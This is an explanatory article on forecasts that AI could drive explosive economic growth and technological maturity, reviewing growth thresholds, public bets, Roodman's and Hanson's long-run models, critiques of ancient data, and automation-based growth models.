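# Forecasts of explosive economic growth and technological maturity

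## What counts as explosive growth and technological maturity?

Explosive growth is a hypothetical acceleration of world economic growth to more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Technological maturity is a hypothetical state in which a civilisation's productive capacity and control over nature are close to the maximum physically feasible. Some researchers expect explosive growth within decades and maturity within a century or so, usually because they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over most human work, including scientific research. Most published growth estimates are much lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Tom Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

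Such a wide gap between forecasts matters outside economics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that if a century of technical change happened in ten years, decisions about new weapons or who may own resources in space would have to be made within years, far faster than human institutions can handle. People disagree partly about how capable machines will become and how they will affect the economy, but also because they use the same words for different quantities.

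### Growth rates and what they add up to

Explosive growth is usually measured by gross world product (GWP), the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. GWP equals population multiplied by average income, so it can double because the population doubles or because average income does. Average income rises only when output grows faster than population, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) points out, and for most of history extra food went largely to feeding extra people.

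Until about 1700, world output took hundreds of years to double. Since 1900 it has grown by about 3 percent a year, according to Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a post for the foundation Open Philanthropy. In the longer study behind the post, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Davidson estimates that growth first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The ancient figures are very uncertain, though growth was clearly much slower then. New technology accounts for only part of the modern 3 percent. In the richest countries income per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, and the rest of the world total comes from population growth and from poorer countries catching up.

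Doubling times make these growth rates easier to picture. At a steady annual rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. For low rates, this is roughly 70 divided by the percentage.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 | 1.05 times | 1.09 times |
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 3% | 23 | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
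| 4.7% | 15 | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 15% | 5 | 8.1 times | 66 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 15 times | 237 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 times | 2,620 times |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 times | about a billion times |

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer the world will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that requires. Doubling takes only 4.7 percent a year. Growing tenfold takes 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its present size. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1 percent over the remaining ten for the economy to still double.

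The phrase "a century in a decade" can imply growth above or below the 30 percent threshold, depending on whether it refers to income per person or GWP. A hundred years of 2 percent growth multiplies income per person about sevenfold, and achieving that in ten years requires roughly 22 percent growth a year. A hundred years of 3 percent growth, the GWP figure, requires 34 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the phrase to technological progress, so their usage does not imply either growth rate.

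Davidson uses two past changes to show what living through a tenfold speed-up would be like. Factories and homes in Britain and the United States switched to electricity between 1880 and 1950; at ten times the pace, the switch would have taken seven years. The first commercial mobile phone came out in 1983 and cost about $10,000, and by 2021 some 3.5 billion people used smartphones; at ten times the pace, that change would have taken about four years.

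Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time instead of staying constant. Suppose output takes 20 years to double, then 10, then 5, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The intervals add up to 40 years, so in the model output passes every finite level before year 40 ends. Such a date is called a singularity, and David Roodman's extrapolation from 12,000 years of output has one in 2047. The equation presumably stops applying before then. Some economists use "singularity" more loosely. William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* uses it to mean a boundary in computing and AI beyond which growth accelerates sharply.

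### Rival thresholds

Davidson set the 30 percent threshold for GWP growth, and "explosive growth" without qualification usually refers to it. He chose 30 percent because it is a round number and ten times the recent rate. Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, used a slightly lower threshold when she defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives GWP growth to 20–30 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, tightened the definition by requiring GWP to exceed 130 percent of its highest value in any earlier year, so that regaining lost output does not count. An economy that lost a quarter of its output and regained it within a year would grow 33 percent but only return to its earlier level. They also define output as what statistical agencies would measure under good conditions, including new kinds of product, so unmeasured benefits would not qualify,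 however large.

People betting on explosive growth have had to define it even more exactly. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, the economist Bryan Caplan took the sceptical side of a wager with Matthew Barnett that pays out if GWP exceeds 130 percent of its previous yearly peak by January 2043. An earlier bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders also pays out if world energy consumption rises that much, which would cover a physical boom that the output statistics missed. Although Caplan had agreed to the 30 percent threshold, he then asked how GWP could "more than double in a year", which would require over three times the growth rate in the bet.

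*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a newer wager, sets the threshold half as high. Moll and Andrew Ho pay if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded up to a year earlier. Otherwise, William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen pay. The odds are four to one, which implies a probability of 20 percent. The population figure includes only humans. Without this rule, output per person could stagnate during a boom if a statistical agency began counting AI systems as part of the population.

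The two kinds of bet could have different outcomes in the same year. The United States produces roughly a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it grew by 15 percent while every other country grew by 3 percent, GWP would grow by about 6 percent. MacAskill's side would win its bet, but Barnett would be far from winning his. Both bets require only a single qualifying year, so a burst of growth followed by stagnation would count as a win.

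Moll and Imas debate a still lower threshold, 10 percent annual growth in advanced economies. Even that would be new for countries at the technological frontier. Cunningham quotes a comparison that puts the peak rates of twentieth-century East Asian economies at around 12 percent, but those countries could adopt technology that already existed. The predictions that Moll and Imas dispute vary widely. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, speaks of 10–15 percent, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent and beyond. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean 100 percent a year, but it could also mean two doublings over the decade, which would need only about 15 percent a year.

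### What output depends on

In growth models, an economy produces output from a few inputs. Labour is the work that people do. Capital is the stock of equipment, buildings and machines, and it grows when people invest part of what they produce. Increasing one input while the other stays fixed brings diminishing returns. Davidson illustrates this with a gift of a billion excellent laptops to the workers who could use them best. Output would rise, but a second billion would help somewhat less, and after ten billion, another billion would make little difference because laptops need people to use them.

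Economists usually measure technology, the remaining input, as total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. TFP growth is the growth that remains after accounting for additional workers and machines. It is smaller than growth in output per worker, because better technology also makes further investment worthwhile. In one OECD estimate from Cunningham's list, AI contributes 0.25–0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, which the OECD economists convert to 0.4–0.9 points of growth in output per worker. Other entries in the list refer to European productivity or to GWP, so the headline figures are not strictly comparable.

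New technology comes largely from research. Economists call ideas non-rival because many people can use the same idea at once. If one factory uses a new solar panel design, every other factory can use it too, whereas a machine can be in only one place at a time. Doubling all the workers and factories should double output, since one could build everything a second time from the same blueprints. Doubling the level of technology as well should more than double output.

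However, ideas seem to get harder to find. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, but growth in income per person at the frontier has only held steady. The returns to research measure this difficulty as the number of times the technology level doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If the value is 0.5, cumulative research effort must quadruple for technology to double.

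Many arguments about AI depend on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. If machines become 1 percent cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by more than 1 percent, the elasticity is above one, and machines take a growing share of spending. If the ratio rises by less than 1 percent, the elasticity is below one, and a growing share goes to workers, who have become the scarce input. For example, an airline with one pilot gains little from a second aircraft. A task that output depends on and that improves slowly is called a weak link, or bottleneck. When the elasticity is below one, a weak link limits the whole economy, however abundant everything else becomes.

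Small differences in the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital can change the long-run picture. Robin Hanson's *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation by Nordhaus in which the number of workers stays constant, the technology embodied in capital improves by 10 percent every year, and the elasticity between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth keeps accelerating because capital gradually takes over more of the economy, so the same 10 percent improvement applies to a growing share of it.

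AI is the usual proposed cause of explosive growth because it could turn labour into something that investment produces. If the manufacturer in the laptop example could also make AI systems that do any work a person could do with a laptop, it would no longer run short of users, and it could invest its output in more laptops and more workers at once. Erdil and Besiroglu call this kind of labour "accumulable". If the AI systems also did research, they would improve technology, including the technology of making AI. This would require very capable AI. Davidson has in mind systems that could replace people in most jobs, including cutting-edge science, starting businesses, and running and upgrading factories.

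### Technological maturity

Technological maturity is a level of capability, however quickly a civilisation reaches it. The standard definition, from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is having capabilities that allow economic productivity and control over nature "close to the maximum that could feasibly be achieved". Bostrom's examples include settling space with self-replicating probes, redesigning human biology and building computers powerful enough to run entirely artificial minds. Bostrom adds in a note that a mature civilisation need not have done any of these things, as long as it could develop and deploy them easily and quickly if it chose to. The definition does not specify how close to the maximum a civilisation must be, and nobody has an index of maturity comparable to the GWP series. Estimates of when maturity might arrive are therefore judgments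 about which technologies are possible and how long they would take to invent.

Technological maturity differs from high output, which also depends on the resources and equipment available. Bostrom stresses that a newly mature civilisation would start with modest resources, a single planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. Since nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to reach even 1 percent of the resources ultimately accessible to it. Output could keep rising throughout that time, but slowly. A civilisation that spreads outward at a constant speed controls a volume that grows with the cube of time, so its yearly percentage growth is about 300 divided by the number of years elapsed. After a thousand years that is 0.3 percent, the growth rate of the late Middle Ages.

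Technology can also advance quickly while measured output lags. Firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a new tool, as the seventy years of electrification suggest, and some gains never enter the statistics. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, report work by Coyle and Poquiz on what GDP leaves out, such as free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds an extreme version of the view that capability can rise without a matching rise in output. In a remark quoted in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), he expects growth to stay at 5 percent a year until a sudden catastrophe kills everyone, in which case GWP would provide no warning.

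Output can also soar with hardly any new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly and repeatedly improve themselves by doing AI research, from an industrial explosion, in which machines build more machines. They expect faster research to set off the industrial explosion by making robots good enough to replace human manual labor. Once such robots existed, however, industry could grow by copying existing machines. If each factory could build and supply a copy of itself every year, industrial capacity would double annually for as long as materials and energy lasted, even if the designs never changed.

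## Does the long record of economic history point to another acceleration?

One way to forecast growth is to look at how it has behaved in the past, setting aside what machines might do. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a forecast based on comparable cases an outside view, and one based on the details of the case at hand an inside view. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compares the two for the world economy. On the inside view, growth in gross world product should settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will eventually catch up. The outside view leads to a very different forecast if the record goes back far enough, because growth has sped up so much since prehistory.

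### The doomsday equation

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. The equation that best fitted their 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, predicted an infinite population around that date. They reasoned that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might cope better with nature and grow faster. Biologists usually assume the opposite, that crowding slows population growth. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

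The date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. For decades, though, the equation did surprisingly well. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the equation's prediction in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. But the equation implies a growth rate of roughly one divided by the number of years left, or 1.7 percent in 1968 and 3 percent in 1994. Actual population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968, as Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), and had fallen to about 1.5 percent by 1994. From then on, the gap between the equation and the actual population widened fast. For 2019, the equation gives about 25 billion people, but there were 7.6 billion.

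It failed because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Worldwide, births per woman fell from 5.0 in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, as part of what demographers call the demographic transition. Roodman follows the economist Oded Galor in arguing that skills paid better as technology advanced, so parents had fewer children and invested more in educating each one.

### Why such equations reach infinity

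Let y be the size of the population or of the economy, and suppose that its growth rate depends on its size:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here s is a constant and B measures how strongly size affects growth. If B is zero, growth is exponential at rate s. If B is above zero, growth is superexponential.

To see why a positive B leads to infinity on a definite date, consider the quantity 1/y^B, which shrinks as y grows. Each year y increases by s × y^(1+B). By the chain rule of calculus, 1/y^B then falls by B × s a year, and this amount is the same however large y has become. Something that falls by a fixed amount every year reaches zero at a predictable time, and 1/y^B can be zero only if y is infinite. Dividing its present value by the yearly fall gives the time left:

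time left = 1 / (B × s × y^B) = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The time until the model's projection becomes infinite therefore depends only on B and the current growth rate. Von Foerster's B was close to 1, and population in 1960 was growing by about 1.5 percent a year, which gives 67 years. For the world economy, a B of 0.55 and growth of 3 percent a year give 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. With that B, the growth rate doubles each time the economy grows about three and a half times larger.

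### More people, more ideas

An equation that fits old data is more convincing if there is a reason for growth to depend on size. The economist Michael Kremer proposed one in 1993. Suppose each person has a small chance of coming up with a useful idea. A larger population then produces more ideas, and since ideas are non-rival, output rises everywhere. In a poor farming society, the additional food keeps more children alive until income per person is back near subsistence, as Thomas Malthus had argued. The larger population then produces still more ideas. If technology grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people, doubling the population doubles the population's growth rate, so B equals 1.

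Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22 in a version of the test that stops in 1960, before the worldwide fall in births. Roodman's own method gives only 0.56 for population since 10,000 BCE. Both values imply acceleration, but at considerably different speeds.

The same loop can run through the whole economy. Roodman illustrates it with an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input grows by four units instead of one, from two to six. Tripling the inputs multiplies output by nine, to 36. Growth accelerates from fourfold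 in the first generation to ninefold in the second, although nobody saves a larger share of their income.

Standard growth models avoid this result by assumption. In Robert Solow's model, from the 1950s, output can increase the stock of capital, but technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates set outside the model. The economy settles into steady growth because its most important inputs are assumed to be steady. Roodman finds that once output can affect every input, constant growth is almost impossible, and simulated economies with plausible values tend to either explode or decay. This is a good reason to doubt steady growth as a theoretical default, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because whether output increases every input, including the number of people, is an empirical question.

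### Roodman's forecast of 2047

To estimate B for output, Roodman built a GWP series from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It begins with four million people living on $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, and ends at $73.6 trillion. He excluded earlier millennia from his preferred estimate because population figures that old are even more speculative and because language, which let ideas spread quickly, may have changed how growth works.

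Roodman's main technical contribution was to add randomness to the growth model. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions push output off its path, and when growth depends on the size of output, a shock in one century alters growth in all later ones. Roodman borrowed a type of equation from financial economics in which small random shocks arrive continuously and compound. He then chose the parameter values that made the recorded history most probable, predicting each observation from the one before. He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so a B of zero is far outside the plausible range. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a probability of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. The median date of explosion is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

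Those odds hold only if growth follows the equation. They account for the randomness of history, and the odds for the date also account for imprecision in the estimates.

The formula above gave 61 years, or 2080 if counted from 2019, while Roodman's median is 2047. The two calculations use the same B but different growth rates. Roodman's equation calculates growth from the size of the economy, with no separate adjustment for recent growth. With his fitted values and the GWP of 2019, it implies growth of about 7.1 percent that year, but GWP actually grew by 2.9 percent. At 7.1 percent, the formula above gives about 25 years, which is close to his median.

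This matters even more for explosive growth, which in the equation begins about six years before output becomes infinite. On the fitted curve, it begins in the early 2040s. If the same equation starts from 3 percent growth in 2019, explosive growth begins in about 2074, and if it starts from 2 percent, in about 2104.

For each period, the table compares growth in Roodman's series with the growth his fitted equation gives without random shocks. The equation's figure is for an economy of the period's average size, which is the geometric mean of output at the start and end.

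| Period | Recorded growth per year | Growth from the fitted equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.17% | 0.26% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.43% |
| 1820–1913 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| 1973–2019 | 3.4% | 4.7% |

For an equation with so few parameters, this is a decent fit to growth rates that differ by a factor of a thousand. But the equation errs in the same direction for long periods. Growth fell by two thirds in the first millennium of the common era, stayed below the curve until 1820, went well above it for 150 years, and has been below it again since 1973. Roodman found a similar pattern when he fitted the model only to the data before each date. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90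 percent of the simulated histories, and the observations since 1990 were all low. Chance deviations should not cluster like this. A smooth curve does not capture what happened in the nineteenth century or what has held growth back since.

Roodman also varied the data. Including the earlier millennia, or using annual instead of once-a-decade figures after 1950, moved the median date of the explosion to between 2041 and 2073. A comparison with an older series by the economist Brad De Long raises more doubt about the forecast. De Long's figures gave a median of 2022. Roodman's own figures, cut off in 2000, gave 2031, so adding the next 19 years of data delayed the predicted explosion by 16 years.

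Roodman does not expect infinite output. When he added exhaustible natural resources to his model, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed as the resources ran out. He thinks the human economy is less stable than it has looked over the past two centuries, which could mean a boom, a crash or some mixture of the two.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes the acceleration of the past two million years as a series of periods of steady exponential growth, each far faster than the last, rather than as a smooth curve. In his preferred version, the hunting economy doubled every 224,000 years, the farming economy doubled every 909 years, and the industrial economy will double every 6.3 years once it fully takes over. Hanson suggests a faster mode may only be able to start once the economy reaches a certain size, density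 or level of technology. It would begin as a small sector and noticeably affect total growth only once that sector had grown large.

On this account, a long stretch of steady growth is normal and is little evidence of whether another jump is coming. Hanson projected the next jump by assuming it would resemble the earlier ones. The farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 150 times faster than the farming one. A similar speedup of the industrial economy would make it double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which Hanson called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

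The range is less precise than it looks because it rests on only three ratios. One of them compares the spread of human hunters with the growth of animal brains over the previous 550 million years, which was not economic growth. Hanson also fitted a simpler model with four modes that matched the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. In that model, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years. The date of the next jump is no more certain. The preferred model put it in 1976 or 1996, both already past when he revised the paper in 2000, and the simpler one gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162.

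A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of about 11.6 percent a year. Hanson explained the slower growth of his own day as part of a long transition towards that rate. If so, growth should have been rising since then, but GWP took 19 years to double after 2000, longer than the 15 years Hanson gave as the doubling time when he wrote.

His account, like Roodman's, leads to a singularity if each growth mode is a hundred times faster than the last, because the jumps between modes come closer and closer together. In a comment on Garfinkel's critique of the long-run data, Roodman points out that the mode after next could arrive within days and double the economy in seconds.

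### How good is the ancient record?

The estimates for early periods are much less reliable than a table of growth rates makes them look. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman relies on the same standard source for this period, an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who defended their numbers with some humour: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

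Output is even harder to estimate. For most of the ancient period Roodman had no independent figures for income per person, so he set it at subsistence in 10,000 BCE and assumed that it rose and fell with population between the few dates for which estimates exist. A curve fitted to output before about 1500 is therefore based mostly on guesses about population. The assumption also makes income per person fall in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death is thought to have made surviving Europeans richer.

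Roodman tested how much the errors might matter by raising or lowering all the estimates, by a factor of almost three for the oldest and by very little for the newest. The median date for the explosion stayed between 2043 and 2050. This test addresses the possibility that the ancient figures are all too high or all too low, but not Garfinkel's complaint that the rises and pauses in the series may be largely invented.

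Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological data, including population estimates from radiocarbon dating, and found the best-grounded series to be at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration before modern times. He thinks growth certainly rose around the Industrial Revolution, but that a single change from slow to fast growth explains this at least as well as acceleration going back to the first farmers. He adds that Kremer's model probably exaggerates how much innovation contributed to early growth.

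In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but drew a different conclusion. He agreed that a 50 percent error in the population estimate for 1 CE would be enough to change whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down afterwards, so the figures from 1 to 1500 should count for little. But he argued that without them there is still a clear acceleration after 1500, where the data are better, and a clear difference between that period and the far longer one before it. He added that a model with several separate growth rates has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit better even if the true process is smooth. Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output (B = 1), although any B above zero ends in a singularity. He was still open to the idea that growth accelerates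 in episodes, and to the possibility that all the episodes are over.

Better data would not show whether there is a rule about when accelerations happen, because the world has only one economic history and it contains only two large accelerations. Roodman considered using separate continents as independent tests, since the Americas had little contact with Eurasia before 1500. He found that the American and African series are too short and uncertain, and that Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that studying it alone changes little.

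### Steady growth since the nineteenth century

The best data, on income per person in the richest countries, show 150 years of steady growth. Anyone who extrapolates the 12,000-year trend of accelerating growth has to explain why growth in these countries did not accelerate in those 150 years.

Davidson thinks the demographic transition explains why growth stopped accelerating. Before about 1880, growth sped up because higher output led to more people, who produced more ideas. Then richer families began having fewer children, and higher output no longer led to more people. Capital and technology could still increase each other, but without an expanding population the feedback was too weak to speed growth up. Frontier economies settled into steady growth, as a rising number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. If this is right, stagnation later this century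 is a real possibility, because a population that stops growing will eventually supply fewer new researchers.

Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. This needs explaining if population growth determines how fast incomes grow. The usual explanation is that the share of people doing research rose, which can continue for a long time but not forever. Roodman concludes that economists can explain the long acceleration more simply than the steady growth that followed it.

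Roodman's equation measures how quickly growth sped up while rising output led to larger populations. If Davidson's explanation is right and that link broke around 1880, extending the curve to 2047 assumes a mechanism that no longer operates. AI systems that can substitute for additional people, for instance, might restore the link, but a curve fitted to population-driven growth doesn't show when such systems will exist.

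The economist Benjamin Jones raised another difficulty in his review of Davidson's report. He has no doubt that growth accelerated, because if incomes had grown at modern rates before 1870, people a few centuries earlier would have been too poor to feed themselves. But he doubts that a past tenfold rise in growth shows that growth could rise tenfold again. The tenfold figure depends on a starting rate of 0.3 percent. From 0.03 percent the rise is a hundredfold, and from zero it is infinite, which by the same logic would make infinite growth plausible. The historical record is evidence only that the growth rate can rise by about three percentage points, and getting to 30 percent would require adding 27.

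Davidson replied that an economist in 1600 could have used this argument against modern growth. Having seen growth rise by at most 0.3 percentage points, that economist would have dismissed 3 percent growth as absurd. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted through several doublings of output, which rules out starting points near zero. His reply rebuts the claim that a large acceleration is impossible, but it does not show that one is likely. Jones still considered 30 percent growth very unlikely, more because of technology and politics than history.

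Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend for the near future, because its data are recent and good, and increasing weight to the longer series for later decades. That seems about right. The steady trend covers a century and a half, roughly an eightieth of the time since 10,000 BCE, and growth rates that looked permanent at the time have changed before, so steady growth is not guaranteed to continue. But forecasts based on the same record have put the next acceleration in 1976, 2031, 2047 and the early 2100s, depending on the equation, the years included and the growth rate assumed at the start. A credible date would have to come from evidence about what could make growth self-reinforcing again.

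## Why would machines that replace workers speed up growth?

If machines could do all the work people do, investment would supply workers as well as equipment. Higher output would then enlarge the workforce again, as it did before the demographic transition. Whether growth would be explosive depends mainly on what the machines cost, how much they produce and how quickly technology improves.

### Why extra machines now run short of workers

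In Solow's growth model, if capital earns a third of all income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26 percent, because each worker has more equipment but no more time to use it. Meanwhile, the number of machines that wear out doubles.

Suppose an economy invests 25 percent of its output, owns capital worth three years of output, and loses 5 percent of that capital each year to wear and obsolescence (depreciation). Investment adds 25/3, or 8.3 percent, to the capital stock and depreciation removes 5 percent, so capital grows by 3.3 percent. If the workforce and technology stand still, output grows by only a third as much, 1.1 percent. Capital therefore becomes larger relative to output, and replacing old machines takes a growing share of investment. When capital reaches five years of output, replacement takes all of the investment and growth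 stops.

Better technology and additional workers keep growth going by making further machines useful. If together they can support growth of 3 percent a year, the economy settles at that rate. Raising the saving rate from 25 to 40 percent would make the economy permanently richer but speed up growth only temporarily. Growth would return to 3 percent once capital had risen from about three years' worth of output to five.

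### Growth when machines do all the work

If machines do every job, including building and running other machines, they never run short of workers. Doubling the machines doubles output, so the ratio of capital to output stays the same however many machines there are. Output and capital then grow at the same rate:

growth rate = saving rate / capital–output ratio − depreciation rate

The calculation is the same as before, but growth no longer raises the capital–output ratio, so growth can continue at the same pace. Economists call this an AK model because output equals a constant, A, multiplied by the capital stock, K. A is one divided by the capital–output ratio. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) interprets A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

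| Saving rate | Capital–output ratio | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 5% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 3 | 5% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 40% | 1 | 5% | 35% |
| 40% | 1 | 10% | 30% |

Full automation does not necessarily make growth explosive. An economy with the values in the top row employs nobody and grows about as fast as the world economy does now. To reach 30 percent growth, it needs a high saving rate and machines that produce output worth as much as they cost in about one year instead of three.

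Trammell and Korinek wrote in an earlier abstract that automating production "typically" speeds up growth. Their September 2025 revision concludes that full automation would dramatically raise the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions, unless an economy saves very little or its machines copy themselves slowly. This exception covers quite ordinary values, since the ratio of three in the top row of the table is close to today's.

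Automation could raise or lower the saving rate. It shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who currently save a larger share of their income. But if retirees own most of the capital and are spending it down, saving could fall.

Workers' share of income falls towards zero in most of Trammell and Korinek's scenarios, though wages need not fall. If machines are even slightly imperfect substitutes for people, abundant machines make human work more valuable and wages rise with output. If machines are perfect substitutes, wages stagnate or grow slowly, and they can fall if land is scarce or investors put their money into robots instead of the equipment people use.

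### How cheap would the machines have to be?

Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth includes an estimate of what an AI worker could cost. Their calculation holds technology constant and divides investment between AI workers and other capital. It uses US figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, and gives labour 70 percent of the weight in production. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than:

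$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20 percent the limit is about $15,000, and at 40 percent it is about $40,000.

They estimate that an AI worker would actually cost about $15,000. This figure combines the price of computing when they wrote with the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and it assumes that AI software becomes as efficient as the brain. At the higher end of Carlsmith's estimates, 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the same equation gives growth of about 6 percent. But hardware prices were halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in about eight years, enough to offset the difference.

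The $15,000 covers chips and electricity but not a robot body. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an industrial robot costs around $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out depreciation, although the price estimate is based on chips lasting three years. Erdil and Besiroglu note that with depreciation of about 30 percent a year, the economy would have to save 40 percent of its output, as some East Asian countries have done.

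The model also assumes that a large number of cheap workers can make up for a lack of equipment, which is less visible but matters at least as much. Growth in the model is fastest when 70 percent of investment goes to AI workers, which leaves each of them with about $6,400 of other equipment, compared with about $424,000 of capital per worker in the United States now. If each AI worker needed as much equipment as an American worker has, capital would be worth about 2.6 years of output. Saving 20 percent of output would then produce growth of less than 8 percent, even before depreciation. For explosive growth, buildings, vehicles and factories would also have to become much cheaper or less necessary.

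Machines can be worth building at higher prices than this. As an economy accumulates capital and technology, wages rise, and eventually a robot costs less than the people it replaces. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, with a third of income going to capital, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. At the US level of capital per worker, a robot that could do any job would be worth buying for up to about $850,000. At that price, robots would be barely more profitable than other investments, so growth would speed up gradually as technology improved. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point if such machines are possible at any price, even if AI progress slows.

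It is also unclear what the additional output would consist of. When the human population doubles, the new people can buy the same goods as everyone else. AI workers do not count as consumers, so explosive growth would require existing people to consume many times more. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this may be harder than growth through a larger population, but point out that raising everyone to the living standards of a country's richest residents would increase output enormously without any new products.

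### How the growth rate itself could rise

The calculations so far hold technology constant. Better technology makes each machine more productive, which lowers the capital–output ratio and raises the growth rate. In the economy in the top row of the table, doubling the level of technology halves the ratio to 1.5, and the machine stock then grows by 11.7 percent a year instead of 3.3 percent. A second doubling raises its growth rate to 28 percent. The two doublings would take about 140 years if technology improved by 1 percent a year, and about 15 years if it improved by 10 percent a year.

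Technology also depends on output, because a richer economy can pay for more research. Erdil and Besiroglu take the returns to research in the US economy to be 0.32, so doubling cumulative research effort raises the level of technology by about 25 percent. If machines do all the work, doubling both the machines and the research effort multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. The economy can then more than double its investment, which makes the next round of growth larger still.

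Increasing returns depend on replacing the workers. With a fixed human workforce, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent. With the 25 percent from better technology, the total increase is about 57 percent, too little to double investment again, so the process fades. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth accelerates even if doubling the machines doesn't quite double output, as long as it raises output by at least 60 percent. The growth rate then rises with the size of the economy, as in Roodman's equation, and the model leads to a singularity.

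When Davidson assumed in a 2021 study that AI could replace workers, most of the growth models he examined predicted explosive growth, including models that economists had designed to explain the steady growth of the past century. In one version, where machines replace labour in both production and research and a tenth of income goes to fixed resources, the feedback is three times as strong as it needs to be for growth to accelerate. Automating only production or only research might not be enough, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

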